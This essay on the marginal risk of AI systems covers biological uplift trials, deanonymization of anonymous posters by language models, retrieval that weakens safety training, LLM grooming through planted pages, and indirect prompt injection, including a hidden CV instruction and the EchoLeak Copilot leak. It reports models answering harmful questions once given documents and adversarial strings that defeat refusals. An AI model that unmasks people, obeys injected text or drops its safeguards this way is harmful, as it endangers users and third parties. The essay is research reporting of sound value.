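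Some evidence suggests that an AI assistant may add little to what a search engine already gives. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a physical technique is easier to copy from video than from text. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot for *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

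In the pilot, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. With four successes among ten people, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three in the internet group, but its own counts add up to two. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The pilot is consistent with some uplift in practical skill, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but it should change almost no one's mind.

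Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Experts had thought that growing cells would be hard for novices because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. It was also the task where AI seemed to help most. In the DNA assembly task, Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently gave participants wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials, which had nothing to do with the participants' manual skill. So part of what looks like a gap between knowing and doing came from incorrect information from the mid-2025 models, and newer models may already have closed some of that gap.

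Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) compared ways of passing on the unspoken know-how of skilled tutors. Novices who received none of it gave clearly worse responses to students than experts did. The experts' own best explanation roughly halved the gap, and one of three explanations written with a language model closed it almost entirely. The estimates are imprecise, and tutoring is mostly verbal, so the result may not extend to physical skills such as keeping a steady hand. It does suggest that the lack of a written explanation is a weaker barrier than it used to be.

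### Experts and novices

Many people who worry about biological attacks think that trials on novices study the wrong group. Past attackers often had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. People with training can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they would probably benefit from a new model first. If regulators wait until a novice succeeds, they may learn about the danger years late.

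Novices far outnumber experts, so helping each novice slightly could add more risk than helping each expert a lot. Suppose that one person in a million would kill on a huge scale if they could. That makes 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. Suppose also that AI raises an ordinary person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and a biologist's from 5% to 10%. The expected number of successful attacks then rises by 0.03 from ordinary people and 0.01 from biologists. These numbers are all invented, and moderately different ones would make the increase from biologists the larger of the two. The example mostly shows that neither group can be ignored, and that people in between, with a science degree and a few specific gaps in their knowledge, may matter more than either.

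Anthropic has published the most evidence on people with training. In a trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview, reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a demanding virology procedure that was already published. The twelve who used the model averaged 64% of the available marks, against 37% for the six who had only the internet, a statistically significant gain. However, the protocols written with the model contained an average of 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, each enough to ruin the whole procedure. Nobody produced a protocol without any, so none would have worked. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would be hard to carry out.

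Since then the models have improved, and the evidence has become more impressionistic. In June 2026 Anthropic asked teams to use Claude Mythos 5 to design a defence for crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists scored higher than all three teams that included specialists in plant disease. The teams did the work in 16 hours, and graders guessed it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. In a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic reported in September, the specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

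Every team in these exercises worked with AI, so the exercises measure how far a model makes up for missing expertise but do not directly estimate uplift. Participants' impressions are a poor substitute for a control group. In Hong's trial, participants with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Anthropic now rejects the argument that its best models only provide what is already available elsewhere. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the company says its tests found that Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, could give someone trying to make a biological weapon capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Outsiders cannot easily check such judgements. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an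 independent critique, agrees with Anthropic that the newer Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace a world-leading weapons specialist. But it objects that this conclusion depends on the opinions of a few experts, only three of them for chemical weapons, and that no third party appears to have assessed the model for these risks before its release.

The September exercises also support the idea that experts gain more. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried them into their plans. OpenAI's 2024 study had provided weak evidence of the same pattern. Its experts gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy and its students 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists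 mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

Nobody seems to have run a large controlled trial of experts in a laboratory, or to have repeated Hong's trial with the models of 2026. One of that trial's authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says part of the reason is that the study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was under way. Experts are also harder to recruit than undergraduates, and success is harder to define when the work is new. The same author thinks such trials should be run about twice a year, and warns that they may understate what a model can do, since many people are slow to learn how to use one. In Hong's trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work.

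### Attacks in which someone consulted a chatbot

Police have found chatbot records after a few real attacks. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said that Livelsberger had used ChatGPT in his planning, and that this was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used it to help build an explosive device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal activity.

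In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal investigators said records from an AI chat application showed that Bartkus had used it to research explosives. They also alleged that another man had sent him materials and stayed with him for some time before the attack.

OpenAI's reply in the Las Vegas case stated the availability premise. It may well have been accurate, but it does not show whether Livelsberger would have found the same information without ChatGPT, or how long that would have taken. Investigators can read what an attacker asked, but they cannot rerun the attack without the chatbot. Livelsberger had military training, and Bartkus allegedly had a human helper, so both might have gone ahead anyway. It is also unclear how representative such cases are, because the police would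 probably never hear of someone who gave up after a refusal or a bad answer. The cases do show that some people who intend violence ask chatbots for help, so N is not zero.

### From general assistants to systems that only retrieve

All of these trials tested general assistants. Participants could hold long conversations with a model, ask it to find the fault in a failed experiment and, in several of the trials, show it photographs. In Hong's and Anthropic's trials, they also used versions without the usual safeguards. Someone who reads one generated paragraph above a list of links gets much less help, so the figure of 4.16 does not apply to AI Overviews.

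Some of the tools were retrieval systems, though. Romero-Severson and colleagues encouraged their AI group to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report. Zhang and colleagues gave their participants a similar tool from Google, limited to one request an hour. Neither trial measured the effect of these tools separately from that of the rest of the assistant. That would take a trial with three groups: one with links only, one with links and generated summaries, and one with a full assistant.

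No one has yet tested this directly, but there is some reason to expect summaries to add less than the assistants in Zhang's trial did. The control groups could already find the pages that a summary would draw on, so much of the advantage in that trial must have come from something other than access to sources, such as explanation, calculation or the model's own reasoning. A summariser that stayed close to one public page would offer little of this, and it would probably add almost no risk of misuse. But a user who asks AI Mode fifteen follow-up questions about why a procedure failed is using it much as Zhang's participants used their assistants, even though AI Mode only answers questions.

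## Public facts that become harmful when put together

The laboratory trials tested the availability premise on instructions, where the danger is that a reader learns how to do something. The premise looks weaker for information about a person. A company's website may list a woman as an employee, a planning application may include her street, and a photograph she posted may show her gym. Anyone can read each page, but someone has to combine them to produce a note telling her former husband where to find her on Thursday evening.

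### The FBI's criminal records

American judges faced this problem before the web existed. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company a state commission had described as dominated by organised crime. The FBI held such records, known as rap sheets, on more than 24 million people, compiled from reports by police forces across the country. It released the records of three of the Medicos after they had died, but refused to release the record of the fourth, Charles. The journalists argued that arrests and convictions are public events, so releasing the record would take away almost none of his privacy.

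An appeals court largely accepted the availability premise as applied to a person, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). Justice Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations, which someone would have to search one by one, and a computerised summary held by one office. He added that nobody would need a legal request to get the summaries if they were freely available. The Court took the term "practical obscurity" from the government's lawyers. It means the protection a fact has because it is hard to find, even though it is not secret.

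The ruling applies more narrowly than its language suggests. It interprets a privacy exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, which governs what federal agencies must release. A footnote separates that question from whether people can sue for invasion of privacy, and cites an earlier decision that a state may not punish someone for publishing a name from public court records. So the case does not stop a company from building a similar summary out of web pages. Keeping public facts hard to gather can also hinder reporting on possible corruption. The journalists in this case wanted to know about a man whose company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman.

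### Obscurity, aggregation and context

Practical obscurity depends on how hard a fact is to find. An old conviction recorded in a county's paper files loses its obscurity when the county puts the files online, even if nobody combines it with other facts.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove describes a different problem, aggregation, in which facts that reveal little separately can reveal a lot together. The three pages about the woman may all be easy to find, and so have no obscurity to lose, but the conclusion about Thursday evening is new. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* outlines Solove's classification of privacy problems, which places aggregation under processing information, separate from collecting or spreading it. This implies that people can lose privacy even when nobody gathers a new fact about them or publishes an old one. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on both obscurity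 and aggregation without separating them when it wrote that a compilation's effect on privacy "outstrips the combined power of the bits of information contained within".

Neither idea distinguishes an acceptable compilation from a wrongful one. A voter who collects everything a senator has said about taxes is also aggregating information. Drawing the distinction requires a theory such as contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004) set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, few patients would mind a doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but most would mind the doctor selling them to a marketing company. The norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is,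 and the terms on which it is shared.

The sale of the medical file breaches these norms even if the file was easy to find and nobody combined it with anything. The note about Thursday evening also breaches them, because the woman's colleagues, neighbours and friends at the gym did not share those details to help her former husband track her. The theory probably gives less guidance on everyday uses of AI assistants, such as looking up a new flatmate, because people have hardly settled the norms for them.

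### How few facts identify a person

Combining public facts can also reveal who somebody is. A fact that is true of a share p of people supplies log₂(1/p) bits of identifying information, so a fact that halves the number of candidates supplies one bit. Picking one person out of 8.2 billion takes log₂(8,200,000,000) ≈ 32.9 bits.

Suppose an anonymous writer mentions three things in posts months apart: a home city of 500,000 people, a profession that one person in 1,000 has, and a birthday without the year.

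| Fact | Share of people | Bits | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 1 in 16,400 | 14.0 | 500,000 |
| Profession | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 500 |
| Day and month of birth | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | 1.4 |

The three facts supply 32.5 bits, almost enough to identify one person. Averaged over all the days of the year, they match about 1.4 people per birthday. Since the writer certainly has this birthday, a searcher should expect about 1.4 *other* people to match, and the writer will be the only match about a quarter of the time. A fourth fact that fits one person in ten raises that to about 87%.

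Bits add up like this only if the facts are independent, and often they are not. If the city is an oil port and the writer is an offshore engineer, perhaps one resident in 50 has the same job. The city and the profession then leave 10,000 candidates instead of 500, and the birthday cuts them to 27. Once the city is known, the profession adds only 5.6 bits. Job, income, education and neighbourhood tend to go together, so a long list of such facts usually narrows the search less than it seems to. Dependence can also help the searcher, since an offshore engineer in a mountain town may be the only one there.

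### Naming the authors of anonymous posts

People are easy to identify from a few neatly recorded facts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) starts from an estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that zip code, sex and date of birth identify 87% of Americans. Forum users usually scatter such details among jokes and complaints, so until recently someone had to read all their posts to find them.

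Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models can infer personal attributes from people's online comments. They gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes, including location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. One person complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The researchers did not use the models to find names.

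Lermen and colleagues went on to test whether a model could identify people by name. So that they could check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and user names, then gave a description of each person to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Its recall, the share of all targets it named correctly, was 67% (226/338), and its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90% (226/251).

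A second experiment started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the models found 45.1% of the accounts, while an older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The models' advantage comes mainly from their ability to use ordinary prose, so the gap can be much smaller on other kinds of data. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on Netflix data, for which the older method was designed. Given only two imprecise film ratings, the older method picked the right person out of 1,000 in 56% to 60% of cases, GPT-5 in 79% and Claude 4.5 in 53%.

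Lermen and colleagues also measured the effect of aggregation. They split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets, by discussion group, and tried to match each user's comments across the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

The newest measurement is *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, October 2026), which tested whether models in 15 configurations could identify the person behind each of 822 artificial interviews, generated from public information about real people. The best five configurations named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. For the six strongest configurations with web search, between 89% and 97% of high-confidence answers were correct, so a searcher could ignore the rest. Web search helped a great deal, but three models could name 15% to 28% of the people from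 their training alone.

Removing names from the text offered limited protection. Wen and Li ran standard masking software on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, and at least one model still solved 85.3% of them. Instructing the models not to identify anybody worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model then withheld the name, its searches had already found that name.

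Success rates for ordinary anonymous people are probably much lower. People who link their accounts to LinkedIn are not trying hard to hide, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, and Wen and Li studied people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. A more realistic test uses 1,250 interviews with professionals, which Anthropic published with identifying details removed. Wen and Li found 43 matches (3.4%) that they could support with evidence, and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports 53. Scientists were easier to identify because they described projects they had also published. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) matched such descriptions to papers, and Lermen and colleagues later named 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these names, so all the figures are estimates. They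 suggest that the risk falls mainly on people with distinctive work and a public record of it.

A model can identify someone even when the user isn't trying to. Ko and colleagues gave models two sets of records, one anonymous and one with names, and framed the task as ordinary analysis. Claude 4.5 still linked the right person to the anonymous record in 16 of 20 cases. Premise 3 of the harmlessness argument, that harm passes through somebody's free choice, doesn't fit this case well, because the user may learn a name they never asked for.

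The systems that searched for names on the web only searched and wrote answers. If an account were truly anonymous, every page they read could be public and none would connect the account to its owner. An answer naming the owner would then contain information that was not available before, contrary to the availability premise.

### Detectives, data brokers and the price of a name

Private detectives, journalists and data brokers were compiling facts about people long before language models, and the practice sometimes led to harm. In 1999 Liam Youens paid an online broker, Docusearch, for information about Amy Boyer. Docusearch sold him her social security number and then her workplace address, which a subcontractor had obtained by lying to her on the telephone. Youens went there and killed her. New Hampshire's Supreme Court later held that a broker must take reasonable care when selling such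 information, because stalking is a foreseeable result.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their models used clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, but argue that the cost has changed. People who make this argument often say the cost has fallen by orders of magnitude. Staab and colleagues measured the difference directly for inferring attributes. They found models 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the researchers themselves, who spent about 112 hours on 520 profiles, or 13 minutes each.

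The evidence on names is less complete. Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per profile, or about $1.50 to $6 for each correct name in the first experiment. They say the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not test this. If an investigator took three hours at $50 an hour, each profile would cost $150, roughly 40 to 150 times what they paid. If the work took half an hour at $30 an hour, it would cost $15, only about 4 to 15 times as much. A hundredfold fall in cost is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured it for names.

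This fall in price would matter even if the models were no better than a good detective. An employer might pay a detective $150 to unmask one critic, but doing the same to a forum of 1,000 people would cost $150,000 with detectives and at most $4,000 with a model. (At the error rate of the first experiment, the model would give about 70 members the wrong name, which is a different kind of harm.) The lower price adds risk mainly by increasing the number of attempts. The added risk is greatest for people who write under a pseudonym, because their main protection was that reading all their posts cost more than most searchers would pay. People whose names the searcher already has face the least added risk, since brokers already sell files on them cheaply.

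### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, a journalist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, said he had pieced the design together from public sources. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, wherever it comes from. The government also argued that even public facts can become dangerous once someone has collected and connected them.

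In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary injunction, partly because he thought the article contained important ideas that were not public. The government dropped the case months later, after others had published similar information, and the magazine printed the article. No higher court ever decided whether a government can ban a compilation of public facts. By suing, the government had also shown readers that Morland's account was worth attention, which is the kind of hazard Bostrom describes.

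If Morland was right about his sources, the facts behind the hydrogen bomb's design were public while the design itself was still one of the country's most closely guarded secrets. Someone still had to work out which facts mattered and how they fitted together, and an AI system that writes long research reports does similar work. A reader who understood Morland's article was still very far from having a bomb, which takes a state's factories, rare materials and years of work, whereas someone who wants to hurt a particular person may need only that person's address.

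## How retrieved documents change what a model will say

Howard Morland's sources were public, but he supplied the reasoning that connected them. The fidelity premise is that an AI summary adds nothing to its sources, so it would not supply such reasoning. If this premise is right, a company can make a question-answering system safe by choosing a model that refuses dangerous requests and connecting it to a collection of harmless documents.

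An and colleagues built their Wikipedia system to test this. They asked eleven language models 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five paragraphs that ranked highest for each question. The questions came from existing safety tests and covered 16 categories, including malware, physical harm and tailored financial advice. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe.

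Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without documents and 9.2% (more than 500) with them. The unsafe answers fell into seven of the categories without documents and all 16 with them. Eight of the eleven models changed markedly.

### Harmless paragraphs and harmful answers

The models had little dangerous material from Wikipedia to repeat. An and colleagues checked the paragraphs with two automated judges and a manual review, and found a harmful answer to the question in only 5.3% of the sets of five, mostly in articles about famous malware. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of the models.

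| Model | No documents | Harmless set | Set with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

The overall rate for Llama-3-8B is the average of its last two figures, weighted by how common each kind of set was:

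0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

81.8% of the unsafe answers came from sets that the judges had found harmless. That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all the sets were harmless. The comparison between 7.9% and 0.3% is more informative. If harmless paragraphs had made no difference, the overall rate would have been about 2%.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that models sometimes repurposed information from the paragraphs. One paragraph described how police follow fleeing cars with GPS trackers, and a model turned it into advice on evading pursuit. Another explained why some people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and a model used it to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. Such an answer could in principle be fully grounded, with every fact taken from the source, and still serve the opposite purpose.

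In other cases the harmful content came from the model's own training. The models gave unsafe answers about as often when told to use only the documents as when they were also allowed to use their own knowledge. A model may also follow this instruction on harmless questions but not on harmful ones. When given harmless questions with irrelevant paragraphs, Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% of them correctly, which suggests that it relied almost entirely on the documents, but it still added its own knowledge to some harmful answers.

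The researchers suspect that the cause is safety training. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful requests that arrive as plain questions. When the same question arrives with five paragraphs and an instruction to answer from them, it resembles a summarising task, and the training to refuse may not carry over. Once the model has begun to answer, it also draws on whatever else it has learned. The researchers did not examine the models' internals, so this is a hypothesis, but it fits their finding that a single paragraph was enough to change a model's behaviour and that more paragraphs generally changed it further.

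Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed when it was given documents, with an overall rate of unsafe answers of about 1%. It was also the most accurate of the eleven models on harmless questions and refused only 3.8% of them, so its safety did not come from refusing everything. Gemma-7B looked almost as safe because it was bad at finding information in the documents, whether harmful or harmless. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the paragraphs contained the answers.

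Retrieval made one kind of attack harder. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that, when added to a harmful question, made Llama-3-8B answer it. Most of these strings stopped working once the system also gave the model documents. Strings tailored to particular documents worked better, but adding a string to the question also changed which documents the system retrieved.

### Changing one thing at a time

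The questions that retrieved harmful paragraphs were mostly about malware, so the table's columns differ in their questions as well as their documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) kept the questions the same in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They put 346 harmful questions, which a language model had written from Wikipedia articles, to five downloadable models under four conditions. The model received no documents, a document containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random documents about subjects such as birds and gardens. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

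All five models gave the most harmful answers when they had a document containing the answer. With the document, Qwen-2.5-7B correctly answered 82.9% of the harmful questions, up from 15.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 41.3%, up from 6.4%. This is a serious failure of safety training but weak evidence against the fidelity premise, since the models were largely repeating Wikipedia articles that anyone who found them could read.

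Documents that cover the same topic but lack the harmful details are a better test of fidelity, because any such details in the answer must come from elsewhere. With these documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave about as many harmful answers as they did without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, though still very few, and Qwen gave clearly more. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents. Given related documents, it correctly stated that they did not contain the information, then listed steps anyway.

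With related documents, the judges flagged many more of Qwen's answers as harmful, but the share that correctly answered the question rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%. The documents seem to have made the model more likely to answer without making its answers much more accurate.

Random documents led to the least harm in every model, which counts against one explanation of why retrieval weakens safety. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) had reported that retrieving even one document weakened safety, that a far more accurate retriever did not restore it, and that the mere presence of retrieval was mainly responsible. If the presence of retrieval were the only cause, random documents, such as articles about birds, should have led to as much harm as the others.

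But the results with random documents do not show that the models' safety training held. Phi-4 refused one question about causing fatal car accidents, calling the subject harmful and suggesting that the user contact the authorities. When given documents about gardening, it replied only that they did not mention the subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish such failures to find an answer from safety refusals. A user who is told that the information is missing may try again with more relevant documents.

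In both Wikipedia studies, testing a model without documents did not establish how safe it would be with them. The models that were safest without documents mostly stayed near the top of the ranking, although Qwen fell from third safest of five to last. The results differed for harmless documents on a related topic. Nine of An's eleven models gave unsafe answers more often with these documents, but only two of the five models in the newer study did, one of them only slightly. *RAG-Safety-Bench* left out requests to write something harmful, such as a misleading speech, and repurposing seems most likely with such requests. It also kept only related documents that an automated check had found to contain no part of the answer, whereas An's harmless sets may have included some that gave partial help.

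Other research does not settle the disagreement. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) cites some studies in which harmless context weakened safeguards and others in which retrieved text made models refuse too often. The effect probably depends a good deal on the model and the kind of request.

### Disagreement between automated judges

Both studies had thousands of answers to assess, so they used language models to judge which were harmful. An and colleagues compared their judge with another and found that the two agreed on 85% of answers. The 15% on which they disagreed is larger than the 9.2% rate for Llama-3-8B, so that exact figure is not very reliable. Errors by the judge are less likely to explain the rise from 0.3%, since the same judge assessed the answers with and without documents. It could still have been stricter with one group, for instance if it misclassified a factual history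 of computer viruses as instructions for writing a virus.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured the disagreement more carefully with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Their three pairs of judges scored 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47. Each judge flagged between 14% and 20% of the answers overall, but they flagged different ones. On questions about fraud, one judge flagged 0.2% of answers and another 16.2%. The judges also passed some answers that gave dangerous details with a disclaimer about educational purposes. The ranking of the four conditions was generally similar whichever judge the researchers used, so it is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

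These results are also hard to apply to products. The newer study tested only fairly small open models, because its questions would have violated commercial models' terms of service and its computing power was limited. The commercial models in An's study date from 2024. Companies also filter what goes into and comes out of the model. The studies show that a safe model may not stay safe when connected to harmless documents, but they give little idea of how often current commercial systems fail.

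### Pages that outsiders write

Both teams treated Wikipedia as a trusted source. It is mostly reliable, but anyone can edit it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin stories. A company that relies on Wikipedia also relies indirectly on the sources its editors cite.

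A system that searches the open web is more exposed to manipulation. The model receives only the few documents that rank highest, so an outsider can change its answer to a question with one page that ranks high for that question, without tampering with the model or outnumbering the honest pages on the web. This is easiest on topics that few other pages cover, which researchers call data voids. Search engines have always had the same weakness, but a list of links at least shows the reader that the only source is an unfamiliar website.

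Some outsiders appear to write specifically for language models. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the Pravda network, which a French government agency exposed in February 2024, published more than 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get them into language models' training data than to reach human readers. Researchers call this LLM grooming. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their training data, which protects the model's stored knowledge but doesn't affect pages that a search component finds later.

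### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and did neither in the rest.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. Only 5% of their 416 answers from four chatbots supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on the claim. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safeguards, and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims that chatbots flagged as false. Their study was also small, since the 416 answers came from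 13 questions asked many times.

The largest test so far, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), is closer to Alyukov's result. It put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from Kremlin propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with it, and the share was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did present the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

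The figure can be much higher when the questions cover only data voids. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that mainstream outlets had not covered. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, including answers that named the source and warned the reader. Mistral presented the claim as true in about a third of all its answers (48% of those that repeated it), and Claude did so in about a fifth (28% of those that repeated it).

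One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. In one answer, Mistral simply said it had. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers varied over eight attempts, from stating the capture as fact to stating that there was no evidence for it, so whether a reader was misled depended partly on chance.

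These results are less contradictory than they seem, because a false answer is unlikely when the question is ordinary and much more likely when a search finds little besides planted pages. Nobody knows how often real users ask questions that lead to such searches. Alyukov and colleagues think it is rare, and they are probably right for most people. It may be more common in the hours after a rumour starts, when many people search for it and no newspaper has checked it yet.

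Alyukov and colleagues also argue that data voids explain their results better than grooming does, because nearly all the citations of Pravda sites were in response to very specific questions that matched Pravda stories. This seems right about their test, but it is less reassuring about manipulation, because an invented event starts out in a data void, since no reputable outlet will have reported it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids deliberately, and Riddle, a publication about Russia, argues that their findings are compatible with NewsGuard's.

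### Sources that need no disguise

The Pravda network may not be the main route by which Russian state material reaches users. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (*LLM grooming, measured*, 2026) studied 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from four AI search assistants, including Google's AI Overviews. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. In a comparison with Sweden's election, the figure for answers in Russian was 20.9%.

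Pravda sites made up only 1% of these citations. Most were to overt Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics, which data voids would not explain. The share did not rise as the election approached, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants choose sources rather than a coordinated campaign. They also found the answers generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source belonged to a state. Even when every sentence in a summary is accurate, a Russian-speaking voter in Riga can get different sources from a neighbour who asks in Latvian.

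False material can also look as if it comes from a reputable source. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by a Russian organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, and 31% used them without naming their source. Demos warned that campaigners place false stories on credible-looking websites so that AI systems will treat the stories as reliable.

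This makes lists of banned sites less effective. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it they appeared for only one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 and 13 of the 34), although a test this small could easily miss a real benefit. One plausible reason is that other pages had already repeated the claims. Lawfare describes how a story can spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick it up from pages with no visible connection to its origin.

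These figures all describe AI systems on their own, but marginal risk depends on what people would otherwise have seen. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a 2026 test that NPR ran with NewsGuard, which compared chatbots with search engines using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. So for this kind of falsehood, replacing a search engine with a good chatbot may well reduce the risk. AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, although many people would regard the summaries as more harmless.

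### Instructions hidden in documents

An outsider can also plant a command in a retrieved document, perhaps in a form that a human reader will not notice. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the instruction, the documents and the question reach the model as a single text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which sentences it should obey. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling any AI system to describe the applicant as outstanding, and a recruiter who reads only the summary may never learn that the line existed.

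If the assistant also has access to private files, a hidden instruction can lead to a leak, even if the assistant cannot send email or upload files. The program that displays the assistant's reply may automatically load an image or other content from an outside address. Any private information the assistant has put in that address then reaches whoever runs the site.

In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that could leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. An attacker only had to send an employee an email, which Copilot could retrieve when the employee asked about something else. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers, so the case shows that such a leak is possible, but not that it is common.

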